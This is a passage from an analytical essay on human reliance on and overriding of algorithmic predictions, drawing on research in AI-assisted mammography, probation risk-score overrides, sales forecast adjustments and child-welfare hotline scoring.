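| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column follows from the other two and the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have given the correct grade 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did that well. The same readers also under-relied on the system, giving a different grade in about a fifth of the cases where it suggested the correct one. We can't calculate *b* from these figures, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram and would have graded some of the 12 with wrong suggestions incorrectly even without one.

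A 2026 experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, comes closer to measuring *b* and used a real commercial AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers first interpreted the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis, and in those 14 the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. If no reader found a cancer with the AI that they had missed alone, readers abandoned roughly 45% of the correct answers they would have reached alone. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with ten readers from England's national screening programme whose median experience was 14 years.

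False alarms had no such effect. In the 14 cases without cancer that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' rate of correctly clearing the patient rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. A single value of *b* can therefore hide a large difference between false alarms, which these readers could dismiss, and missed cancers, which they were less likely to find when the AI had left them unmarked.

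The AI also seemed to change how people looked at cases, according to eye-tracking data. For cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with it. These small differences are evidence against the assumption that people examine a case as carefully as they would alone before considering the advice.

Slightly wrong advice can mislead people. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. The six breast radiologists often followed the altered advice.

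Researchers put many wrong suggestions into these experiments to measure how people respond to them, so the results are a poor guide to overall accuracy. The loss from over-reliance is *b* multiplied by the number of cases in which only the person would have been right, so even a high *b* reduces accuracy only slightly if there are few such cases. The Radiological Society of North America reports that 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it when reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had the disease. Their reading time did not clearly change.

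### Explanations that persuade

Many researchers hoped that explaining each prediction would help people tell good advice from bad, which would raise *a* and lower *b*. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a weakness in the evidence for this. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had made people more accurate, but the model alone had been more accurate still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model's help 75%, and the model alone 87%. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their accuracy, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

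Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions right. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages that supported the answer (for reviews) or a short written argument (for law school questions).

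People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help and 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time, which is not significantly different from 89%. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, this type of explanation made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when the model was wrong.

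These effects can cancel out, as the four-cell calculation shows. If a person and a model are equally accurate, only the model is right as often as only the person is, so raising *a* and *b* by the same amount leaves the total unchanged.

Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the model's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The model made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the model less.

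They also tried explanations that argued for the model's second most likely answer as well as its first when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but the teams were no more accurate overall. Doubting a model helps only if the person can then find the right answer. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert-written explanations of this kind still said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether explanations improve decisions.

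### Knowing where a model fails

People would use a model best if they knew which of its predictions to doubt. The model's stated confidence is one guide, and Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out what happens if people rely on it completely. In their set-up, a person can accept the model's answer at no cost or solve the case at a cost of λ points. A correct decision earns one point and a wrong one loses β points. Write *h* for the chance that the person solves a case correctly and *c* for the model's confidence, which they assume is calibrated. Accepting then pays *c* − (1 − *c*)β on average, and solving pays *h* − (1 − *h*)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

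*c* ≥ *h* − λ/(1 + β).

Below this threshold, the person ignores the model's answer, so the model's accuracy there makes no difference. Suppose the person is always right, a correct decision earns one point, a mistake loses one point, and solving a case deducts half a point. The threshold is then 75%. Consider two models on 100 cases. The first is certain and correct in 40 cases and 70% confident in the other 60, so it is right in 82. The second is certain and correct in 60 cases and guesses in the other 40, getting half of them right, so it is right in 80. With the first model, the person accepts 40 answers and solves 60 cases, earning 70 points. With the second, the person accepts 60 answers and solves 40 cases, earning 80 points. The less accurate model helps more because it saves the person more work, although the final decisions are all correct with either model.

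Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's expected score instead of their own accuracy. On artificial data designed to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's average score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. On real data about loans, reoffending and hospital deaths, the expected score usually rose, but the score based on actual outcomes always fell. The users were simulated, and the main results assumed they made no mistakes on cases they solved themselves. The work proves that the most accurate model isn't always the best teammate, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to train a better one.

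People can also learn from experience where a model fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%. The new version's errors are among elderly patients, but the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them when she no longer should.

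They tested the idea with an online game in which people decided whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Players couldn't tell from an object's appearance whether it was defective, but they could learn when Marvin failed, because its errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and declining Marvin's answer and computing the right one earned nothing. Someone who always accepted would break even on average, so players could come out ahead only by learning when to trust Marvin. Learning the rule was easier when it involved few features and had no exceptions.

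Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. Their results improved if the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. If Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. When a wrongly accepted answer costs four times what a correct one earns, a small rise in over-reliance can outweigh a five-point gain in accuracy.

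Ordinary retraining produces many such reversals. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 past cases and then on 5,000. The second version got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the first had got right. The AUC still improved in all six comparisons, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have missed the reversals. Penalizing new errors during training made reversals less common and, up to a point, reduced accuracy only slightly.

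## What overrides do to risk scores in probation

Part of a probation officer's job is deciding when to override a model's risk score. The records for each person under supervision include the risk category the model assigned, any category the officer chose instead, and whether the police later arrested the person. Researchers can therefore compare the model alone with the officer and model together on the same people. They can't measure how well officers do alone, because officers see the score before they decide.

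### How an officer changes a category

The US federal probation service supervises people released from federal prison and people sentenced to probation instead of prison. Its officers assess them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a points table like Burgess's. An officer scores 15 items on criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, social networks and attitudes, for a total of 0 to 18 points. A total of 0 to 5 means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. The category guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

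An officer who thinks the score is misleading can override it by assigning a different category. Federal policy names four grounds for a "policy override": a sex offence, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with a long criminal record. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer has to justify it in writing. A supervisor reviews every request, and under the policy, overrides should be fairly rare.

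### The federal record

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017, and checked whether each was arrested for a new crime in the following 24 months. Officers had overridden the risk category of 27,480 people (10.6%), moving about 99% of them to a higher one. For the overridden people, the researchers calculated the AUC with the original categories and again with the officers' categories.

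| Type of override | People | AUC of original categories | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **All** | **27,480** | **0.67** | **0.56** |

These figures cover only the people whose category an officer changed. Everyone else kept the same category, so the loss across the whole caseload is much smaller. An earlier study of 58,524 people in the same system, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), gives enough detail to estimate it. Officers had overridden 9.4% of the categories, and the published arrest rates imply that the overrides lowered the AUC for everyone from about 0.70 to about 0.67.

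The whole-caseload figure matters because an AUC for overridden people alone can make officers' judgment look worse than it was. Suppose officers correctly recognised that 1,000 people with low and moderate scores were all high-risk, and moved all of them to the top category. The AUC within that group would drop to 0.5 because everyone in it would now be in the same category, but the ranking of the whole caseload would improve. In the federal data, the ranking got worse for the whole caseload as well as for the overridden group.

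### Why the ranking got worse

Most of the damage came from grouping people whom the score had separated. The next table shows how the 27,480 overridden people were distributed across the categories and what share of each group had a new arrest within two years.

| Category | Share of the group, by score | New arrest | Share of the group, after override | New arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 9.7% |
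| Low/moderate | 34% | 18.7% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 19% | 27.9% | 17% | 16.9% |
| High | 0.1% | 18.2% | 62% | 16.9% |

People who scored moderate were arrested at four times the rate of people who scored low. Only 33 people scored high, too few to matter. After the overrides, 62% of the group was in the top category, and they were no more likely to have a new arrest than people in the category below.

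Sex-offence overrides did this most, as 93% of them put the person in the top category. The AUC counts a pair of people in the same category as half right. The published figures imply that 31% of the pairs it compares were tied before the overrides and 89% after. Even if the officers had put every remaining pair in the right order, the AUC could not have exceeded about 0.56. Discretionary overrides were milder. Three-quarters of those for low-risk people moved them up by a single category, which helps explain why the AUC fell by only 0.04.

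Officers have reasons to err towards a higher risk category. Thornton's *A Risky Business* found that probation officers consciously made defensive decisions because they feared getting it wrong. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, by MHS, a publisher of risk instruments, notes that overrides can come under scrutiny after tragic and violent events. An officer has more to fear from that scrutiny after leaving a future murderer in the low category than after supervising a harmless person too closely.

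But the upward bias isn't the whole explanation. In a 2018 Canadian study by Guay and Parent, summarised by Cohen and colleagues, assessors moved 144 people down and only 93 up. The AUC for those people also fell.

The officers' written reasons point to another cause, which is that they were counting the same evidence twice. Officers cited substance abuse, the most common reason, in 25% of discretionary overrides, non-compliance in 12%, and criminal history in 10%. The PCRA already scores all of these, and more than half of the reasons repeated something in the score. The radiologists made the same mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. The officers may have thought that the PCRA gives a serious drug problem too few points, but the arrest records don't support their corrections.

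Officers made another 36% of discretionary overrides for reasons that belonged under the policy headings, such as mental illness or violence. Cohen and colleagues also call this double counting, though the label fits less well because the PCRA doesn't score mental illness. Officers also moved some people up for reasons unrelated to risk, such as wearing a location monitor or owing fines, both of which make more work for the officer.

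### Did closer supervision prevent the arrests?

One objection is that a higher category also brings more supervision. If an officer correctly judges that a man with a low score is dangerous and moves him to the top category, the extra supervision may keep him out of trouble. The study would then count the override as a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of categories, so supervision can't explain the lower rates in the upper categories. But both sets contain the same 27,480 people with the same arrests, so the two overall rates have to match, whether supervision prevented thousands of arrests or none.

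Their matched comparison doesn't answer the objection either. They paired 25,180 overridden people with people who had similar scores and backgrounds but no override. Holding the final category constant, they found that the overridden people had less than half the odds of a new arrest. But holding that category constant largely undoes the matching. Although a low-scoring woman whom an officer moved to "high" is paired with another low scorer, the calculation compares her with people whose scores put them in "high". We would expect her odds of a new arrest to be lower than theirs.

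In this comparison, people whom officers moved to "high" risk had a lower arrest rate than people whose scores put them there. The comparison can't show whether overridden people were riskier than others with the same score, or how supervision affected them. The researchers also left the type of offence out of the matching, because including it would have excluded too many people convicted of sex offences.

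The 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues is more useful here because it separates people by both their original and final category. This is what happened to people who scored low, with those who scored high for comparison.

| Category by score | Final category | People | Contacts per month | New arrest within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 17,881 | 1.1 | 4.0% |
| Low | Low/moderate | 928 | 1.6 | 3.6% |
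| Low | Moderate | 358 | 2.1 | 4.8% |
| Low | High | 1,272 | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| High | High | 3,350 | 3.3 | 32.0% |

Low-scoring people whom officers moved to the top category had almost three times as many supervision contacts as those left in the low category. The probation office also paid for treatment for 55% of the low-scoring people with an override, compared with 10% of those without one. Yet the arrest rates in the first four rows are nearly the same.

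These figures rule out the strong form of the objection. People in the last two rows had about the same number of contacts, but their arrest rates were 4.2% and 32.0%. If the officers had been right to put them in the same category, supervision would have to have worked far better on the people with low scores. A weaker form of the objection is still possible, because the table would look the same if officers had picked out people whose true risk was 6% and supervision and treatment had cut it to 4%.

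How plausible that is depends on what supervision achieves, which randomised trials have tested. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice guide to programme evaluations, Hyatt and Barnes assigned 447 high-risk probationers in Philadelphia to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary supervision. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in new offences of any type. LSE's *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (2015) adds that the time to a first arrest was almost identical, while more of the intensively supervised group absconded or spent time in custody. LaForest used score cut-offs in Pennsylvania's parole system to compare similar people under different levels of supervision, and also found more parole violations under closer supervision but little effect on new arrests.

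Supervising low-risk people less seems to do little harm. Another Philadelphia trial, also in CrimeSolutions, reduced their supervision and found no effect on their offending. *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* (Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp, 2016) likewise concluded that a federal policy of lighter supervision had not compromised community safety.

Treatment might do more than contacts. In *An Intensive Supervision Program That Worked*, Paparozzi and Gendreau (2005) compared 240 high-risk parolees in a programme that stressed treatment services with 240 under traditional supervision, and concluded that the programme worked. Overridden people in the federal system got much more treatment than others with the same scores, so treatment may have kept some of them from being arrested. But contacts alone are unlikely to have prevented enough arrests to hide a large amount of good judgment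 by the officers.

### A study in which overrides seemed to help

In Georgia, a risk score from 1 to 10 places parolees under standard, high or specialised supervision, and parole officers can change the level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. When officers had raised the level, the rearrest rate within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than when they had followed the score, depending on which other differences the study adjusted for. When officers had lowered the level, the rearrest rate was not significantly different from when they had followed the score.

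The researchers say officers were assigned to parolees at random. They could therefore have run a strong test by comparing parolees whose officer often raises levels with parolees whose officer seldom does. Instead, they compared parolees whose level an officer changed with parolees whose level stayed the same, and officers don't choose whom to override at random.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that this selection should hide a benefit, because the officers picked people with more violent records. But those people also had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime than the parolees whose level stayed the same, and were about a year older. The study counted any new felony or misdemeanour arrest, and a man with one serious assault on his record may well be less likely to be arrested again than a man with a long string of thefts. The estimated benefit was also smallest in the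 analysis with the most adjustments. Some of the benefit may be real, but the study can't separate the effect of the override from the effect of whom the officers chose.

Among parolees for whom the score recommended high supervision, 56% of those whom officers moved up to a higher level had a new arrest, compared with 63% of those who stayed. Measured by AUC, these overrides would be poor predictions, because the people moved up were arrested less often. But if the closer supervision lowered their arrest rate, moving them up was a good decision.

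### Other places and instruments

The federal pattern is common elsewhere. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight instruments for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. The review concluded that overrides are frequent and don't improve prediction. Like the federal averages, these can't show whether officers were right to move the overridden group as a whole, because each AUC is calculated only within that group.

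Studies that include everyone avoid this weakness. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario. Assessors overrode the risk category in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted categories generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) also found that overrides made predictions worse among young offenders in Ohio, but only about 7% had an override and the difference was not statistically significant.

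A partial exception comes from Orton's master's thesis on the Ontario data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014). For people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the adjusted risk categories predicted new sexual offences slightly better than the original ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The adjusted categories predicted general, violent and non-violent reoffending significantly worse.

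Officers distrust and override general risk instruments most in cases of sexual offending. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, found that one such instrument predicted new sexual offences with an AUC of 0.74, so the distrust was largely misplaced. Overrides reduced its accuracy, especially for people convicted of sex offences, whose risk the assessors raised too far. The assessors had relied partly on characteristics unrelated to risk.

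Duwe and Rocque tested overrides of an instrument that Minnesota had built to predict sexual reoffending. According to Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*, a Minnesota committee assigns each person a risk level before release. Its members include the head of the prison or treatment facility, a police officer, a treatment professional, a caseworker and someone who works with victims. In 2012 these committees overrode the instrument in about half of all cases, and their risk levels predicted new sexual offences less well than the instrument's did. The evidence is thin, because only 26 of the 650 people in the study were arrested for a new sex offence within four years, and the comparison with the committees used only 441 people.

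Schmidt, Killen and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, studied 1,259 young people and found that the instrument predicted reoffending well overall. For the 10.8% with an override, prediction after the override was no better than chance.

### What an arrest count leaves out

Supervision categories have purposes besides prediction. An AUC for new arrests gives a drug arrest and a rape the same weight, but a probation service may reasonably watch someone with a low risk of committing rape more closely than someone with a high risk of shoplifting.

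The 2016 federal study allows a partial check, because it also counted arrests for violent crimes, including sexual assault. Among people who scored low, 0.6% had such an arrest within a year, whether officers had left them at low or moved them to the top category. Among those who scored moderate, the figure was 5.3% either way. So the officers don't seem to have picked out people who were more likely to be violent, unless supervision again hid the difference. The numbers are small, with about eight such arrests among the 1,272 low-scoring people moved to the top category.

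Some overrides were temporary placements rather than forecasts. Federal policy at the time recommended putting everyone convicted of a sex offence in the highest category while the officer investigated, then moving people down if they turned out not to be dangerous. Both federal studies used first assessments, so they included many people whose category was still temporary. An AUC of 0.51 fairly measures how little that temporary category reveals about risk, but not how well officers judged risk after investigating. The service has since told officers to finish the investigation before they assign a category.

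Public confidence is another reason for overrides. In Minnesota the risk level determines how widely the authorities notify the community about a person's release, and a committee may not want to defend a low level to the neighbours. Arrest data can't prove that political judgment wrong, but closer supervision takes officers' time. The 1,272 low-scoring people whom federal officers moved to the top category received roughly 2,500 more contacts a month than they would have at the low-risk rate. The officers could have spent that time on people with a 32% arrest rate. A service that wants closer supervision for reasons of severity or public confidence can also order it openly, without recording the person as high-risk.

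Overrides also let officers account for facts the score doesn't contain. Orton and colleagues give the example of someone with a high score who is physically incapacitated, which is similar to Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. Such cases call for lowering the person's risk level, which federal officers hardly ever did. Of the 62 people they moved from low/moderate to low in the 2016 study, 6.5% had a new arrest, compared with 10.9% of those left at low/moderate. The difference is in the right direction, but the lower rate is based on only four arrests.

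Cohen and colleagues don't recommend banning overrides, despite their results. Officers who couldn't override might ignore the categories and supervise low-risk people closely anyway, or change the answers to individual items until the total was what they wanted. Changing the answers would be worse than an open override, because the records would no longer show what the model had predicted. Developers of risk instruments have suggested capping overrides at anywhere from 2% to 10% of assessments, but nobody has worked out the best rate.

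## When adjusting a forecast makes it more accurate

Probation officers mostly made predictions worse when they overrode risk categories. Demand planners, who adjust companies' sales forecasts, have a somewhat better record. It is also easier to see which of their changes help, because they change a number instead of a category, they adjust forecasts for hundreds of products, and the actual sales figures arrive within weeks.

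### How planners change a forecast

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes how four companies forecast demand. At the start of each month or week, software calculates a "system forecast" for each product from its past sales, typically with a running average that gives recent sales more weight. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then meet, review promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news about customers, and agree on a final forecast. Some of what they bring is private information, meaning relevant facts that they know but the model doesn't use, such as a half-price offer planned for next month.

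"Forecast value added" is the error of the system forecast minus the error of the final one, so a positive figure means the adjustment reduced the error. According to *Overview of Forecast Value Added* (2024), one aim of the method is to eliminate waste. If a meeting changes a forecast but its error stays the same, the company has spent money on the meeting without improving accuracy.

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 boxes of a cleaning product in each of four months. The errors below are percentages of actual sales.

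| Month | Planner's reason for the change | Final forecast | Actual sales | Error before | Error after | Value added (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Recent sales look strong | 640 | 580 | 3.4% | 10.3% | −6.9 |
| February | Promotion | 900 | 800 | 25.0% | 12.5% | +12.5 |
| March | A customer has left | 450 | 500 | 20.0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| April | Recent sales look weak | 590 | 625 | 4.0% | 5.6% | −1.6 |
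| **Average** | | | | **13.1%** | **9.6%** | **+3.5** |

In February the planner overestimated the promotion's effect and added 300 boxes when 200 would have been right, but the change still halved the error. An adjustment helps whenever it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should have been. The changes in January and April went in the wrong direction, so they would have made the forecasts less accurate at any size.

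### Evidence from company forecasts

The best-known study of forecast adjustments, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four companies: makers of medicines, food and household cleaning products, and a retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

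The evidence on adjustments is thinner than 60,000 forecasts suggests. In the 2006 version of the study, the retailer supplied 55,740 of the 66,068 forecasts, and its staff left about nine in ten of those alone. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of theirs. That leaves about 12,500 adjusted forecasts, for which the 2006 version gives these errors:

| Adjusted forecasts | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
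|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments increased the mean error but slightly reduced the median error, so most of the increase came from a minority of very bad forecasts. Percentage errors also exaggerate that increase. If actual sales are 100, a forecast of 300 has an error of 200%, but even a forecast of zero has an error of only 100%.

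*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) puts the manufacturers' overall gain from adjusting forecasts at 3.6 percentage points, and says it would have been over 20 points if planners had been allowed to lower forecasts but not raise them. The larger figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Across all 7,405 of the manufacturers' adjusted forecasts, keeping the system forecast wherever planners had raised it would have cut the mean error by about 9 points, still more than twice the actual gain.

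The retailer's upward changes look very inaccurate partly because its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold, not how much would sell. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because a stock of 550 would cover all but the most extreme demand. The study then counted this safety margin as error. But the planners called these figures forecasts, which could mislead colleagues, and they had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was acceptable.

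The retailer's results also show how much the value added by an adjustment depends on the original forecast. When planners lowered forecasts, they cut the mean error by 12 points, to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given an error of 24.5% on the same forecasts.

A later paper, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less encouraging about adjustments in general. It analysed about 147,000 publicly available forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments typically helped, especially when large.

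### Why size and direction matter

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the effect of size to the nerve it takes to make a large change, which senior managers will notice if it goes badly wrong. Planners therefore tend to make one only when they have good information, such as news of a promotion or a lost customer. They may make a small change because the information is unreliable, or just to show that they are doing their job. A consultant also told the researchers that planners in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, before they tire. This suggests that planners aren't responding only to information about the products.

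Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction, which fits this account. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the rates were 74% for the larger half and 55% for the smaller half, the latter little better than chance. For downward adjustments, they were 79% and 63%.

Many small adjustments to forecasts are probably reactions to noise, the random ups and downs in any sales record. Planners studied the latest movements in a sales graph and often ignored older data, and people can find a reason for almost any movement. Fildes and Goodwin retell an example from December 2003, when the price of US government bonds rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein and fell half an hour later. Bloomberg attributed both movements to the capture.

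Optimism is the most likely reason that upward changes do worse. Planners hear about promotions from enthusiastic sales and marketing colleagues. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes went in the wrong direction and another 32% went too far. Of the upward changes that planners made just after a wrong-direction change, 43% also went in the wrong direction. Such repeats should be rare if the extra sales had merely arrived a month late, an explanation the researchers considered. Downward changes also had more room to help, because the system forecasts they replaced had a larger mean error.

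The private-information explanation is harder to confirm. None of the four companies kept effective records of why planners had changed a forecast, so the researchers used the size of a change as a stand-in for the quality of the information behind it. The 2025 analysis found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond more to irrelevant or uninformative cues. According to Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change, even though the error may be due to chance. Private information can explain why some large changes work so well, but many adjustments probably contain little of it.

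### Telling a broken leg from a cold

Meehl gives the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. The broken leg is the ideal case of private information because it is certain, its effect is obvious, and the formula can't account for it. Most facts that tempt people to depart from a model are less clear.

The odds are 9 to 1 that the professor will go to the cinema on a given Friday. A new fact makes "he'll stay at home" the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays when he stays at home as on those when he goes. A broken leg easily meets this condition. But if he has a cold on 30% of the Fridays when he stays at home and on 10% of those when he goes, a cold is only three times as common when he stays at home, and it lowers the odds to 3 to 1. A colleague who treats every cold as a broken leg will therefore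 be wrong on three-quarters of the Fridays when he has one.

The colleague's reason does make a visit to the cinema less likely, but not by enough to reverse the prediction. Reversing a more accurate model's prediction takes stronger evidence. If the professor went on 95% of Fridays, a fact would have to be more than 19 times as common on the Fridays when he stayed at home as on those when he went.

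People don't easily learn from experience which exceptions justify overriding a forecast, because any one kind of exception is rare. Being able to adjust the number helps, because people can lower the forecast from 90% to 75% instead of either ignoring the cold or treating it as decisive. Planners can do this too, but they often adjust too far.

### Half model, half manager

One remedy is to let a formula decide how far to adjust the forecast. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' judgments with simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better of the two. This 16% gain implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They also assessed a simple rule that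 weights the model and the manager equally.

This is statistical combination, which needs a separate forecast from the manager. A planner's final forecast isn't separate, because the planner started from the model's figure. Averaging the system forecast with the final forecast halves every adjustment.

In the cleaning product example, halving the adjustments would cut the average error from 9.6% to 5.7%, because every month the planner went either too far or the wrong way. Real planners sometimes adjust too little. At the manufacturers, 47% of downward changes were in the right direction but too small, so halving those would make the forecasts less accurate. Two-thirds of upward changes were too large or in the wrong direction, so a company would have more reason to shrink them. The 2025 analysis found that statistically correcting adjusted forecasts for bias improved them.

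### When a fault made the scores wrong

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how professionals respond to wrong scores. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that used public records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child being taken into care was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, which made many scores wrong, though usually not by much.

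De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The extra investigations also seem to have been justified, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families in this range whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

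Workers could make these corrections without noticing the fault, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct information in the family's records themselves. Some of their private information was therefore data the model should have had. The study is good evidence that people with their own access to the facts can limit the harm from a broken model. It doesn't show that they would improve on a working one, and it includes no comparison with the accuracy of the model alone.

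The evidence that workers corrected wrong scores is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all reports that displayed the supervisor rule, but 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. This gap is weak evidence of correction because reports that displayed the rule correctly were riskier, so workers would have investigated more of them anyway. In a later analysis of the same data, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found signs that the mistaken rule had led workers to investigate too often, but they had only 41 such cases, too few to be sure. They also found that the fault had not occurred at random, so families with wrong scores may have differed from others in ways that affected the decision. Their analysis still supports the finding that workers caught many of the scores that were too low.

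Many of these workers had learned to make decisions before the model was introduced, and their replacements may be less able to work without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. A wrong score may also matter more if it is extreme. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

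### People with an algorithm and a language model

In a classroom experiment, people who adjusted a machine's recommendations did better than the machine alone. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants manage the stock of a swimwear item, a blazer and a pair of trousers in a game based on H&M sales data. In each period, the player, human or machine, decided how many items to order. Sales earned a profit, and unsold stock cost money. The score was the profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

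| Arm | How it worked | Who set the order | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | It estimated demand from past figures and ordered up to a target stock level | Algorithm | 0.376 |
| Algorithm and language model | The language model received the algorithm's recommendation, the product description and the dates | Language model | 0.482 |
| Person with algorithm | The person saw the algorithm's recommendation | Person | 0.466 |
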